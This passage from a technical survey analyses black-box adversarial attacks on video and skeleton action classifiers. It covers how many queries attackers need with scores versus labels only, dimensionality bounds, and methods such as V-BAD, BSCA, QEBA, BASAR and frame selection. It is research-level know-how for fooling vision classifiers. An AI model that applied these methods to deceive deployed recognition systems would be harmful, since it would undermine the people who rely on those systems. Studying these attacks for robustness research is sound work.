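v = (1/√q) Σ sign(aᵢ) uᵢ,

and its cosine with w is (1/√q) Σ |aᵢ|. Squaring this gives two kinds of terms:

1. There are q terms of the form aᵢ². Each has an average of 1/d.
2. There are q(q − 1) terms of the form |aᵢ||aⱼ|, where i and j differ. Each has an average of 2/(πd). The 2/π is the average product of the absolute values of two independent standard normal variables, and the components of a random unit vector behave like such variables after rescaling.

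Adding these up and dividing by q gives

expected squared cosine = (1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1).

Xu and colleagues use this formula for the rescaling step in ARS-OPT. Ma and colleagues derived it earlier in 2025, and they also give the average of the cosine itself, which is approximately √(2q/(πd)) when d is large.

Dividing q/d by this formula shows how many times better the exact slopes are:

| Directions tested (q) | Advantage of exact slopes over signs |
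|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1.53 |
| 200 | 1.57 |
| very many | π/2, or about 1.571 |

The number of dimensions cancels out, so an attacker who sees only signs needs at most about 57% more directions to match one who sees the exact slopes. With a single direction, nothing is lost because the attacker only needs to know which way to move along it. With many directions, not knowing the size of each slope does limited harm because random directions rarely have slopes far larger than the rest.

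The result assumes that the directions are perpendicular, that the boundary is smooth enough for g to have a gradient and nearly straight over the distance of the test step, and that all the signs are right. The original Sign-OPT drew its directions independently, but independent directions are nearly perpendicular when d is much larger than q, and Ma and colleagues analysed a version with perpendicular ones. If the attacker has measured the old distance with an error larger than the changes in g, most of the test points will fall on the same side of the boundary whatever their direction, so the attacker still needs one precise binary search per round. Rounding can cause similar errors if the attacker has to save each clip with whole-number pixel values.

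Finally, the formula is only about direction. With exact slopes, the attacker also learns how steep g is and can choose a step size accordingly. The attacker can't learn this from signs, so ARS-OPT uses extra queries to measure the slope along its combined direction.

### Where the queries go

The table uses these results to compare how many queries one gradient estimate takes under different kinds of feedback. It assumes that the attacker wants an estimate as good as one built from 200 exact slopes, and that finding each precise distance takes 15 queries, as in the example above.

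| Feedback and method | Queries for one estimate |
|---|---|
| Scores, one query per direction and one for the starting point | 201 |
| Labels, one sign per direction and one precise distance | about 330 |
| Labels, a precise distance for every direction | about 3,000 |

Estimating from labels takes about 1.6 times as many queries as estimating from scores if the attacker measures only the signs of the slopes, and about 15 times as many if the attacker measures the slopes themselves. Some score-based attacks test each direction forwards and backwards, which takes 400 queries for 200 directions. By this count, they use more queries than the sign-based method.

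If losing the scores makes so little difference at the boundary, something else must explain the large query counts in this field. It is probably d, which is in the denominator for both scores and labels. The cosines that Jiang, Ma and colleagues measured for their score-based attacks allow a rough check. One of their baselines estimated the gradient for individual pixel values from 96 queries, testing 48 random directions both ways. Its average cosine with the true gradient was 0.0030 on 32-frame UCF-101 clips. If the frames were 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for I3D, the predicted cosine √(q/d) is 0.0032 for 48 directions.

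A cosine of 0.003 is an angle of 89.8 degrees, so even with scores the estimate was almost at right angles to the true gradient. V-BAD did better, with a cosine of 0.0047, and fooled I3D on 98% of UCF-101 clips in targeted attacks. Jiang, Ma and colleagues concluded that an attack doesn't need an accurate gradient. With an inaccurate one, though, it has to take a very large number of small steps that each help slightly. The squared cosine grows in proportion to q, so doubling the cosine takes four times as many directions.

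The comparison covers only the queries used to estimate the gradient at the boundary. A hard-label attacker must also reach the boundary and return to it after each step, which takes binary searches that a score-based attacker doesn't need. When the attacker moves patches by whole pixels instead of slightly changing pixel values, there may be no gradient to estimate. In that case the factor of π/2 doesn't apply, and a failed candidate again gives the attacker no measure of progress.

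### What score-based video attacks do with scores

Between 2019 and 2023, most research on query-based video attacks assumed that the attacker could see scores. The main attacks generally propose a random direction, check how the score changes, and alter the video accordingly, but they differ in how they choose the directions.

V-BAD begins each step by running the frames through public image networks to get a rough change for every pixel. It then divides each frame into an 8-by-8 grid and assigns each cell a weight, so the attacker estimates 64 numbers per frame instead of one for every pixel value. To find the weights, it draws 24 random sets, submits the clip once with each set added and once with it subtracted, and averages the sets according to the resulting scores. Each update to the clip takes these 48 queries.

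*Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses the movement in the video to choose directions. The attack computes a map of how each part of the picture moves and uses it to rearrange random noise so that pixels with the same motion receive the same noise value. It submits two clips to test whether the loss falls along this direction, and a third to check whether the updated clip fools the model. Zhang and colleagues compared it with V-BAD in untargeted attacks on I3D and on TSN2D, a network built on two-dimensional image filters. They limited changes to 3% of the pixel range and counted each failure as 60,000 queries, the full budget.

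| Target model and dataset | V-BAD | Motion-Excited Sampler |
|---|---|---|
| I3D, UCF-101 | 8,819 queries, 97.0% success | 4,748 queries, 98.0% success |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 5,064, 100% | 3,915, 100% |
| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 4,047, 99.8% | 2,717, 99.0% |
| TSN2D, UCF-101 | 17,638, 91.1% | 5,353, 99.0% |
| TSN2D, HMDB-51 | 2,405, 100% | 831, 100% |
| TSN2D, Kinetics-400 | 2,623, 99.8% | 1,715, 99.8% |

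V-BAD's average query counts on I3D are 2.4 to 4.4 times those in the original V-BAD paper. The stricter limit on changes is a likely reason, along with differences in the trained models and clips. Failed attacks can't explain the gap on HMDB-51, because V-BAD succeeded on every clip in both studies. Differences in set-up can evidently change query counts by more than the factor of 1.57 between signs and slopes.

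The same study shows that some scores are more useful than others. Zhang and colleagues ran their attack with three losses on clips from 30 UCF-101 categories. The best loss used logits, the raw numbers that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. With this loss, the attack succeeded on every clip against I3D and averaged 6,876 queries. With a loss based on probabilities, it succeeded on 90% of clips and averaged 13,217 queries. With cross-entropy, which uses the logarithm of a probability, it succeeded on 80% and averaged 17,362.

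Most of that difference comes from failed attacks, each counted as 60,000 queries. Successful attacks average about 8,000 queries with probabilities and 6,700 with cross-entropy, close to the figure for logits. Logits seem to help mainly on clips where the other losses fail, perhaps because the model is very confident about those clips. In one failure that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model had labelled a clip "golf driving" with a probability of 0.9999, so a small change was unlikely to have much effect. If a service rounded that probability to two decimal places, the attacker would keep seeing 1.00 and learn no more than from the label.

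*Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the directions further. Its attack, Geo-TRAP, draws random noise for a single frame, then shifts, rotates, stretches or skews it to produce the noise for each of the others. Describing these changes takes at most six numbers per frame, so each direction in the running example needs 37,728 random numbers instead of 602,112. In targeted attacks on Jester, a dataset of hand gestures, Li and colleagues reported about 73.55% fewer queries than the Motion-Excited Sampler and a success rate about 1.8 percentage points higher. They describe the attacker as collecting predicted labels, but Geo-TRAP needs scores because it subtracts one loss value from another to decide which way to move.

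*Cube-Evo* (Zhan, Fu and colleagues, April 2023), which presents another black-box attack, describes recent work on video systems as mainly an effort to reduce the number of parameters the attacker has to search. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the number of dimensions adds far more queries than the missing scores do. It also means that the query savings in these papers come largely from better directions, which an attacker at the decision boundary could in principle test with labels.

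### One attack with and without scores

Comparing query counts from different papers reveals little about the value of scores, because the search methods usually differ as well as the feedback. The closest thing to a controlled test uses BSCA, an attack from *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2022).

Bullet-screen comments are viewers' remarks that float across a video as it plays. BSCA uses an image-captioning model to write a comment about the clip's first frame, then adds several white copies to the video. A small recurrent network learns by trial and error where to place each copy and how transparent to make it. Its reward is log(1 − p) minus a small penalty if the comments overlap, where p is the probability of the true label.

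This reward depends heavily on partial credit for failed placements. One that leaves p at 0.92 earns −2.5, while one that lowers it to 0.71 earns −1.2, so the agent learns to prefer placements like the second. If the attacker sees only labels and has to treat p as 1 for every failure, both placements earn the same very low reward.

In 2023 Jiang, Chen and colleagues ran BSCA with scores and with labels only, as a baseline for their own patch attack. The attacks were untargeted and limited to 10,000 queries, and the averages include failed attacks.

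| Target model and dataset | Fooling rate, scores | Fooling rate, labels | Mean queries, scores | Mean queries, labels | Occluded area, scores | Occluded area, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 70.9% | 59.4% | 4,222 | 4,821 | 6.93% | 6.31% |
| C3D, Kinetics-400 | 90.3% | 81.1% | 2,217 | 3,003 | 4.49% | 4.20% |
| Non-local, UCF-101 | 78.2% | 68.3% | 3,405 | 5,059 | 3.67% | 3.37% |
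| Non-local, Kinetics-400 | 73.7% | 60.7% | 4,252 | 6,820 | 3.82% | 3.48% |
| TPN, UCF-101 | 82.1% | 65.3% | 3,151 | 5,724 | 4.26% | 3.91% |
| TPN, Kinetics-400 | 64.9% | 67.6% | 5,966 | 5,597 | 7.19% | 7.21% |

In five of the six pairs, removing the scores lowered the fooling rate by 9 to 17 percentage points and raised the mean number of queries by 14% to 82%. With TPN on Kinetics-400, the label-only version did slightly better on both measures. That difference is small enough to be chance, because BSCA's search is random, so even two runs with the same feedback would differ.

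Failed attacks account for much of the rise in queries. If each failed attack used all 10,000 queries, successful attacks on C3D with UCF-101 needed fewer queries with labels (about 1,280 on average) than with scores (about 1,850). On TPN with UCF-101, the averages were about 3,450 with labels and 1,660 with scores. These averages also cover different clips, and the clips on which BSCA succeeded with labels alone were probably easier.

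The patches were slightly smaller in the five pairs where labels did worse, but this probably explains only a little of the gap. When Chen, Wei and colleagues increased the number of comments from two to four, the occluded area rose by 3.2 percentage points and the fooling rate rose by 10.9 points. At that rate, the table's largest difference in area, 0.62 points, would account for about two points of fooling rate.

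A bigger worry is that BSCA's results vary so much between studies. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported a fooling rate of 90.1% for the score-based version against C3D on UCF-101, with an average of 4,273 queries. Jiang, Chen and colleagues got 70.9% with almost the same average number of queries. This 19-point gap is larger than any gap between score-based and label-based results in the table. Chen, Wei and colleagues must have allowed more than 10,000 queries, since another of their averages is 10,473, and their comments covered slightly more of the video.

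Chen, Wei and colleagues also ran a test that shows how far an attacker can get without a score to indicate partial progress. They placed comments at random, with as many tries as BSCA had used queries. The attacker needs only labels to see when a placement works. Random placement fooled C3D on 68.8% of UCF-101 clips, compared with 90.1% for BSCA, but in the other five combinations of model and dataset it was only 1 to 8 percentage points behind. The random comments covered more of the video (7.8% to 9.0%, compared with 4.8% to 7.5% for BSCA), which gave them some advantage.

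Many of BSCA's successes may therefore be due more to luck than to learning. In the published settings, the agent updates its choices once every 500 queries, so an attack that succeeds after 1,280 queries has had only two updates. Where random placement works nearly as well, removing the scores can't make the attack much worse. The gap would probably be larger on a task with fewer successful placements.

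BSCA was also designed to work with scores rather than labels. When Jiang, Chen and colleagues placed white comments with their own label-only search, they fooled C3D on 65.3% of UCF-101 clips while occluding about the same area. That success rate is roughly halfway between BSCA's rates with labels and with scores, so at least some of the gap between labels and scores in the table seems to come from BSCA's search method.

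## How much does the size of a video add to the search?

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a clip of 16 frames of that size has 2,408,448. If the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of values, the clip takes 16 times as many queries as the image. Real attacks don't follow this rule closely, because neighbouring values in a video are related and an attacker rarely needs the smallest possible change.

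### Counting the values

The one-bit formula from the previous section gives the expected squared cosine between the true gradient and an estimate built from q labels. With q = 200, it is about 127.7/d, where d is the search dimension. The table lists the square root of this value and the number of labels each clip needs to match the image's value.

| Input | Values (d) | Typical cosine from 200 labels | Angle to the true gradient | Labels needed to match the image |
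|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 224×224 image | 150,528 | 0.029 | 88.3° | 200 |
| 16 frames, 112×112 | 602,112 | 0.015 | 89.2° | about 800 |
| 16 frames, 224×224 | 2,408,448 | 0.007 | 89.6° | about 3,200 |

The attacker can't avoid the extra cost by keeping to 200 labels and accepting a worse estimate. If the ray distance g is smooth, a well-chosen step along a direction with cosine c lowers it by at least

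c²‖∇g‖² / (2L),

where ‖∇g‖ is the steepest slope and L is a limit on how quickly the slope can change. With 16 times as many values, c² is 16 times smaller, so each step makes a sixteenth of the progress. The attacker can use more labels per step or take more steps, but the total is about 16 times higher either way. This assumes that the slope and L are the same for the image and the clip, which they may not be.

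### What optimisation theory proves

Derivative-free optimisation is the study of how to minimise a function without access to its slopes. Several results in this field give lower bounds on the number of queries any method needs to guarantee a given accuracy.

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied methods that can only ask which of two points has the lower value. They assumed that the function is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl that curves upwards at no less than some minimum rate) and that its slope changes at a limited rate. If each answer is right with a fixed probability above one half, then for the hardest such function the expected error after T comparisons is at least

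c₁ exp(−c₂T/d),

where c₁ and c₂ don't depend on T or d. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes at least (d/c₂) ln(c₁/ε) comparisons, which is proportional to d.

They also considered comparisons that become less reliable as the two values get closer. With Gaussian noise, the bound on the error is proportional to √(d/T). The bound has the same form when the method receives noisy values instead of comparisons, which is consistent with the small difference between labels and scores in the previous section. In all of these bounds, 16 times as many dimensions require 16 times as many queries for the same error.

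A counting argument explains the dependence on d. If the minimum could be at any of ten positions along each of d coordinates, there are 10^d possibilities. Each yes-or-no answer can at best rule out half of those remaining, so finding the minimum takes at least d × log₂ 10 queries, or about 3.3 per coordinate. That is at least 500,000 queries for the image, 2 million for the running example and 8 million for the larger clip.

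These bounds describe the hardest functions, but the query counts guaranteed for known methods also grow with d. The attack ARS-OPT adapts a method that Nesterov and Spokoiny published in 2017 for convex functions. In the version by Xu and colleagues, the constant that controls momentum contains the square of the one-bit formula. Under the standard analysis of such methods, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy is then roughly proportional to d/q. Each round takes about q queries, so the total is roughly proportional to d, whatever the value of q.

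Without smoothness, the worst case takes more queries. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a lower bound on the number of queries that grows almost with the square of the dimension, even when every query returns the exact value of the function. The bound covers convex functions that may have sharp creases but whose value can't change by more than the distance moved. For the hardest of these, 16 times as many dimensions could require almost 256 times as many queries.

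Neither lower bound sets a minimum for attacks on real classifiers, because a network's ray distance needn't be convex and a typical network isn't the hardest case. The type of error also differs. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) distinguishes noiseless comparisons from ones that return the wrong order with some probability. A classifier normally gives the same clip the same label every time, so a hard-label attack is closer to the noiseless case.

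The required accuracy matters even more. In the first bound above, once the acceptable error ε is larger than c₁, the lower bound on queries falls to zero and is uninformative. An attacker who accepts any change below a fixed limit may well be in that situation. HopSkipJumpAttack's 20,000 queries on a 224-by-224 image amount to one for every 7.5 values, far fewer than the counting argument requires for finding the minimum.

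### When a good enough answer costs no more

Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance D from the clean input. The attacker estimates the boundary's normal from q labels, then moves from the clean input along that estimate. If the estimate has cosine c with the true normal, the attacker reaches the boundary at distance D/c.

If the attacker may travel at most R, the estimate is good enough once c reaches D/R. The typical cosine is about √(2q/(πd)), so the attacker needs

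q = (π/2) · d · (D/R)² labels.

Now suppose the limit allows a typical change of r per value. The total distance allowed is then R = r√d, which grows with the size of the input. Substituting this gives

q = (π/2) · (D/r)²,

and d has disappeared. If D is 200 and r is 8 steps out of 255, the attacker needs about 980 labels for the image and for either clip. The larger search space makes the estimate worse, but the larger total change allowed makes up for it exactly.

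This works only if the boundary is equally far away in all three cases. Consider a simple video classifier that runs an image network on each of 16 identical frames and averages the scores. The shortest change that flips the label alters every frame in the same way. If a single image needs a change of length 200, the clip needs that change in each of its 16 frames, for a total length of √16 × 200 = 800. The formula then gives about 15,700 labels, 16 times as many as for the image.

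However, an attacker who knows that the frames are identical can use the same random change in all of them. The search then has 150,528 dimensions instead of 2,408,448 and again takes 980 labels. Frames in real clips differ, and real networks do more than average the frames' scores, so the number of labels needed in practice depends on how much of the useful change repeats from frame to frame.

### Searching where the gradient is

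Pixels within an image are also related to their neighbours. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) used this to reduce the number of queries HopSkipJumpAttack needs. It works the same way, except that it draws its random directions from a smaller space of n dimensions inside the full space of m pixel values.

Let ρ be the length of the part of the gradient that lies in the smaller space, as a fraction of the gradient's full length. For very small test steps, the expected cosine of an estimate from B labels is

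c_n · ρ · √(B/n),

where c_n is close to 0.8 when n is large. Reducing n improves the estimate, but leaving out part of the gradient makes it worse. What matters is n/ρ², which can be called the effective dimension. A random choice of smaller space gains nothing, because ρ² is then about n/m and the effective dimension is still m.

Searching a smaller space of smooth patterns works better. Li and colleagues used 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the 150,528 pixel values, and found that ρ could reach 0.5. At that value, the effective dimension is 9,408/0.25 = 37,632, a quarter of the full number. With 100 labels, the formula gives a cosine of 0.02 in the full space and 0.04 in the smaller one. Li and colleagues report about 0.06 for the smaller space, which doesn't follow from their formula with ρ = 0.5.

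They built the smaller space in three ways:

- **Enlarged images:** The attacker draws random noise for a 56-by-56 image and enlarges it smoothly to 224 by 224.
- **Low frequencies:** The attacker combines only the coarsest wave patterns, from the same family that JPEG compression uses.
- **Common gradients:** The attacker computes gradients for 280,000 images on five local networks and keeps the 9,408 directions that account for most of their variation.

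Li and colleagues tested targeted attacks on ResNet-18, an image network, with 50 pairs of ImageNet images. An attack counted as a success if the mean squared change to the image fell below a limit. The limits in the table correspond to typical changes of about 8 and 2.5 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel values.

| Typical change allowed | Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | Enlarged images | Low frequencies | Common gradients |
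|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 8 steps | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 8 steps | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 2.5 steps | 5,000 | 2% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 2.5 steps | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 2.5 steps | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

The enlarged-image version does roughly as well as HopSkipJumpAttack with half as many queries. It succeeds on 74% of pairs after 10,000 queries, compared with 84% for HopSkipJumpAttack after 20,000. Under the stricter limit, the figures are 32% and 28%. The formula predicts that it would need only a quarter as many queries, since its search has a sixteenth as many dimensions. One possible reason for the gap is that the attack sets its step length from the current distance and the round number, so it doesn't take longer steps when the estimate is better.

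The common gradients did no better than simple enlargement, even though they took far more preparation. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 examples may be too few to find the best directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

The same idea could apply to time. If an attacker draws noise for four frames of 28 by 28 pixels and enlarges it to 16 frames of 112 by 112, the search has 9,408 dimensions, as many as Li and colleagues used for a single image. Whether this reduces the query count as much as it does for images depends on ρ, which could be higher or lower for video. Geo-TRAP builds the noise for every frame from one frame's noise, and its savings are some evidence that the approach could help, though the number of dimensions may not account for all of them.

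### Larger inputs make labels less reliable

The calculations so far assume that every label gives the right sign, which is harder to ensure as inputs grow. The slope along a typical random direction gets smaller, so a slight curve in the boundary can determine the label instead. To prevent this, the theorem by Li and colleagues requires a test step that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

A bigger input calls for a shorter test step to avoid errors from curvature, but a longer one to survive rounding. If the attacker has to save pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, rounding erases most of a random change unless the typical value moves by about 0.5. The test step must then have a total length of about 194 for the image, 388 for the running example and 776 for the larger clip.

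Li and colleagues ran into the rounding problem when they tested their attack on commercial image services. They rounded each test image before submitting it, then used the change that remained after rounding in their average. This removes the mismatch between the planned and actual change, but the test step still has to be large enough that rounding doesn't erase it. Searching fewer dimensions makes curvature less of a problem, because the slope along a typical direction is then a larger fraction of the full slope.

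### The same attack on images and clips

Opt-attack, by Cheng and colleagues, is the best candidate for a direct comparison because researchers have run it on both images and video. When Wei and colleagues tested it on 16-frame clips, the median number of queries for an untargeted attack ranged from about 12,400 to 18,700, depending on the model and dataset.

In the closest published image test, by Chen and colleagues, Opt-attack reached a median L2 distance of 5.26 on ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries. Spread over 150,528 values, this is a root-mean-square change of about 3.5 steps out of 255. If the changes follow a bell curve, the mean absolute change is about 2.8 steps. On the video clips, it was between 1.8 and 4.3 steps.

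With a similar number of queries, the average change per value was about the same for images and clips. If C3D received frames of 112 by 112 pixels, as it normally does, its clips had four times as many values as the images. If queries grew in proportion to the number of values, the clips would have needed about four times as many queries for the same result.

The attack on video did worse than the attack on the image by L2 distance. For C3D on UCF-101, the mean absolute perturbation was 4.25 steps, which implies an L2 distance of at least 12.9 if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the clip has 602,112 values. That is about two and a half times the distance on the image. Whether the extra size seems to have made the attack harder therefore depends on the measure.

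Other differences prevent a firm conclusion. Chen and colleagues fixed the number of queries and measured the distance, while Wei and colleagues reported how many queries each attack used before it finished. An attack that stops earlier uses fewer queries and leaves a larger change. ResNet-50 has 1,000 possible labels, compared with 101 or 51 for the video models. Some of the video models are also inaccurate even on clean clips. A cleaner test would run one attack on one video network with clips of different lengths and sizes, using the same limit on the change per value.

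Wei and colleagues restricted their own version of Opt-attack to parts of each frame in 30 clips. Reducing the share of pixels changed from 75% to 31% lowered the median number of queries from 16,085 to 12,336, and every attack still succeeded. This is a 23% reduction, compared with the 58% expected if queries scaled in proportion to the number of pixels changed. The changes to the remaining pixels also became larger, so the attacks used fewer queries but gave a worse result.

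### BASAR: attacking a moving skeleton

Some action classifiers work from a skeleton, a list of joint positions or angles for each moment of a movement, instead of pixels. In *BASAR*, Diao, Shao and colleagues (2021) presented an attack on such classifiers that needs only labels. They believed it was the first black-box attack on these classifiers that doesn't rely on a surrogate.

A skeleton usually has fewer than 100 values per pose. With 25 joints and three coordinates each, a movement of 60 poses has 4,500 values. The running example has about 134 times as many. At the skeleton's input size, the one-bit formula gives a cosine of 0.17 from 200 labels.

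However, having fewer values also gives the attacker less room to hide a change. People notice when a bone changes length or a single joint jerks, even if the movement is small. BASAR therefore looks for a physically natural motion that is close to the original but that the model mislabels. Diao and colleagues count a motion as natural if bones keep their lengths and joints stay within the angles a human body allows, and they call the set of such motions the natural motion manifold.

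The attack starts from another motion that already has a wrong label, or the target label in a targeted attack. Each round alternates between the class boundary and the set of natural motions:

1. **Random exploration.** BASAR takes a sideways step, as the Boundary Attack does, but gives different joints different weights.
2. **Aimed probing.** It then steps towards the original motion, again as the Boundary Attack does.
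3. **Manifold projection.** It looks for a nearby motion that respects the joint limits and bone lengths and has accelerations similar to the original's. This calculation runs on the attacker's computer. If the model no longer gives the wanted label to the result, BASAR goes back to the motion from before the projection and moves only part of the way towards the natural one.

The projection can end with a motion that is only partly natural, because the attack gives priority to keeping the wrong label.

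Diao and colleagues tested BASAR on three networks. ST-GCN and MS-G3D treat the skeleton as a graph of joints connected by bones, while SGN also uses each joint's type. HDM05 and NTU 60 are datasets of recorded human motion, and the Kinetics-400 skeletons come from software that estimates poses in YouTube videos. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an extended study, gives the average number of queries per motion. Each cell shows the untargeted attack first and the targeted attack second.

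| Target model | HDM05 | NTU 60 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 3,636 / 8,862 | 7,337 / 15,724 | 7,167 / 15,234 |
| MS-G3D | 3,722 / 9,111 | 14,640 / 23,227 | 7,190 / 15,416 |
| SGN | 974 / 277 | 623 / 260 | 228 / 180 |

These averages depend more on when the search stopped than on how hard the task was. Untargeted attacks could run for at most 500 rounds on HDM05, 2,000 on NTU 60 and 1,000 on Kinetics-400. In five of the six untargeted results for ST-GCN and MS-G3D, the average is between 7.2 and 7.4 queries per permitted round, so most of these attacks probably ran until the limit.

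Attacks on SGN used fewer queries but produced much worse results, so the low query counts don't mean that SGN is easy to attack. Diao and colleagues found that the search on SGN usually converged sooner but had difficulty improving the motion any further. On HDM05, the average deviation in joint positions was 11.53 for SGN and 0.13 for ST-GCN.

Every BASAR attack succeeded, as expected when the search starts from a misclassified motion, so the share of adversarial motions that look natural is a more useful measure. In untargeted attacks on HDM05, that share was 99.6% for ST-GCN, 60.5% for SGN and 0.1% for MS-G3D. Without the projection step, it was zero for all three. The Boundary Attack also succeeded on every motion, but on ST-GCN it changed bone lengths by an average of 10.6% on HDM05 and 235% on NTU 60, compared with 0% and 4.8% for BASAR.

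In a study, 50 people saw an original HDM05 motion beside an altered one and judged them to be the same in about 90% of cases. The share was 94.6% for natural motions and 84.7% for the others, so the projection made the changes harder to spot. Diao and colleagues also added the projection to another attack, RayS, which they had adapted to motions, and its success rate on SGN with HDM05 rose from 73.1% to 96.0%.

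BASAR still used thousands of queries against ST-GCN and MS-G3D, on inputs that are probably more than 100 times smaller than a video clip. A random walk allowed many rounds can use thousands of queries even in a small space, so having few dimensions doesn't guarantee a low query count. BASAR's projection step is also hard to transfer to ordinary video, because no short list of rules, like bone lengths and joint limits for a body, describes which pixels look natural. Diao and colleagues suggest learning such a description from a large video dataset.

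## Does changing fewer frames, regions or patterns save queries?

An attacker can make the search smaller by leaving most of the clip unchanged. Four frames of the running example contain 150,528 values, as many as a single 224-by-224 image. But the attacker has to find out which four frames to change, and the change usually has to be stronger when it is limited to those frames.

### When a smaller search saves queries

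Suppose the attacker may change a fraction f of the clip's values, and those values contain a fraction s of the gradient's squared length. The effective dimension from the previous section is then f/s of the full number, so the attacker needs f/s as many labels for an equally good estimate of the gradient. If the decision boundary is flat, the shortest change that reaches it is 1/√s times as long as before. For four frames out of 16, f is 25%:

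| Share of the squared gradient in the four frames (s) | Labels needed | Shortest L2 change | Typical change per altered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 2.0 times as long | 4.0 times as large |
| 50% | 50% | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 90% | 28% | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |

Four frames picked at random from a 16-frame clip contain a quarter of the squared gradient on average, so changing only those frames saves no queries and quadruples the change to each altered value. Selecting frames reduces the total number of queries only if the chosen frames contain more of the squared gradient than random ones, and if finding them takes fewer queries than they save.

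### Ranking and removing frames

Wei and colleagues added frame selection to Opt-attack, which looks for the direction with the shortest ray distance. Opt-attack starts in the direction p = x̂ − x, where x is the clean clip and x̂ is a clip from another class. Wei and colleagues multiply p by a mask M, a block of ones and zeros with the same shape as the clip, and change only the values where M is 1. To turn surfing into billiards, their targeted attack chooses frames as follows:

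1. Start with the billiards clip and put back one frame of the surfing clip. Submit the result and record the label and its probability. Do this separately for each of the 16 frames.
2. Rank the frames for which the label was still "billiards". A high probability means that the attack hardly needs the billiards version of that frame.
3. Go down the ranking and restore the surfing frames one after another. Each time, check the label and, if it is still "billiards", measure the ray distance in the new direction.
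4. Leave the frame clean if the mean absolute perturbation stays within a limit ω, or if it is lower than the best so far.

A second mask limits the changes to the parts of each frame that stand out visually. A saliency detector finds these parts on the attacker's computer, which uses no queries. Wei and colleagues limited changes to the most salient 60% of each frame in untargeted attacks and 80% in targeted ones.

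The ranking takes 16 queries. If measuring a distance takes 15 more, as in the earlier examples, checking every frame for removal takes up to 256. The attack repeats this selection for each starting clip it tries, so each clip takes up to 272 queries.

The ranking is also the only step that needs a probability. An attacker who sees only labels could instead rank the frames by ray distance, measuring it once with each frame restored. This would take about 240 queries per starting clip instead of 16, so hiding the probability would add queries but wouldn't stop the method.

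Wei and colleagues reported these median query counts and mean absolute perturbations for C3D on UCF-101, with perturbations in steps out of 255:

| Version | Untargeted queries | Untargeted perturbation | Targeted queries | Targeted perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-attack on the whole clip | 17,997 | 4.25 | 207,944 | 9.09 |
| With frame selection | 16,292 | 4.09 | 313,229 | 7.81 |
| With frame selection and region masks | 12,940 | 3.03 | 167,217 | 10.86 |

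In untargeted attacks, frame selection alone saved 9% of the queries, and combining it with the region mask saved 28%. The small saving isn't surprising, because frame selection still changed more than 12 of the 16 frames on average. The region mask removes 40% of every frame without using any queries.

Across the four combinations of model and dataset, using both masks together saved between 27% and 32% of queries in untargeted attacks. Frame selection alone was less reliable, and it raised the median number of queries by 19% on LRCN with UCF-101.

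### Why frame selection made targeted attacks more expensive

Wei and colleagues found that choosing frames took 39.75% of the queries in targeted attacks, compared with about 12% in untargeted ones. If that share applies to the median in the table, choosing frames took about 124,500 queries and everything else took 188,700. The smaller search would then have used about 9% fewer queries than the original one, but choosing its frames took several times as many queries as it saved. Frame selection alone also raised the targeted median in two of the other three combinations and lowered it by 4% in the third.

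The attack used more queries, but the average perturbation over the whole clip fell from 9.09 to 7.81 steps. Within the altered frames, it was 10.47.

Adding the region mask brought the query count for targeted attacks below that of plain Opt-attack, but the perturbations were larger. The worst case was LRCN on HMDB-51, where the median query count fell by 8% and the average perturbation more than tripled, from 3.86 to 12.80. Wei and colleagues suggest that the salient regions of the clean clip may contribute little to the target class. For example, a mask drawn around the surfer in the clean clip can exclude most of the billiard table in a clip of the target class. They also say that the search gets stuck in poor solutions and stops early, which may account for some of the saved queries.

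Their choice of settings also affected the number of queries. In a test on 30 clips, they removed frames with no limit on the perturbation. The targeted attack then changed only about 4.5 frames and took a median of 209,826 queries, with an average perturbation of 5.0 over the clip. With the limit used in their main experiments, it took 323,615 queries and the perturbation was 8.5. They preferred to keep the limit because it spread the changes more evenly, with an average of 11.1 steps within the altered frames instead of 16.7.

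### Training a network to choose the frames

Choosing frames would take fewer queries per video if the attacker could learn from earlier videos which frames to change. Wei, Yan and Li (2020) tried this with SVA, in which a neural network chooses the frames and improves its choices by repeatedly querying the target model. The method still takes many queries for each video.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* (Wang, Sha and Yang, 2021) trains the network in advance on other videos. The network receives the difference between the clean clip and a clip from another class, and picks one frame to restore. If the label is still wrong, the reward is 1 and the network picks another frame. If the correct label returns, the reward is 0 and selection ends. The reward for picking the same frame twice is −1.

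These rewards require only labels, so the untargeted version works in the hard-label setting. For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues also fine-tune the network using the probability of the target class as the reward. They combine the selected frames with a region mask. In targeted attacks, the mask covers the salient parts of both clips, so it does not exclude the billiard table.

They also replaced Opt-attack with Sign-OPT, which uses one query per random direction instead of measuring a distance for each. To show how much each change saved, they included Sign-OPT on the whole clip in their comparison. An attack stopped when the mean absolute perturbation reached 3 steps (9 for targeted attacks) or after 1,000 rounds. Each cell gives the mean number of queries for untargeted attacks, then for targeted attacks.

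| Target model and dataset | Opt-attack | Wei and colleagues' attack | Sign-OPT | Sign-OPT with learned frames and regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
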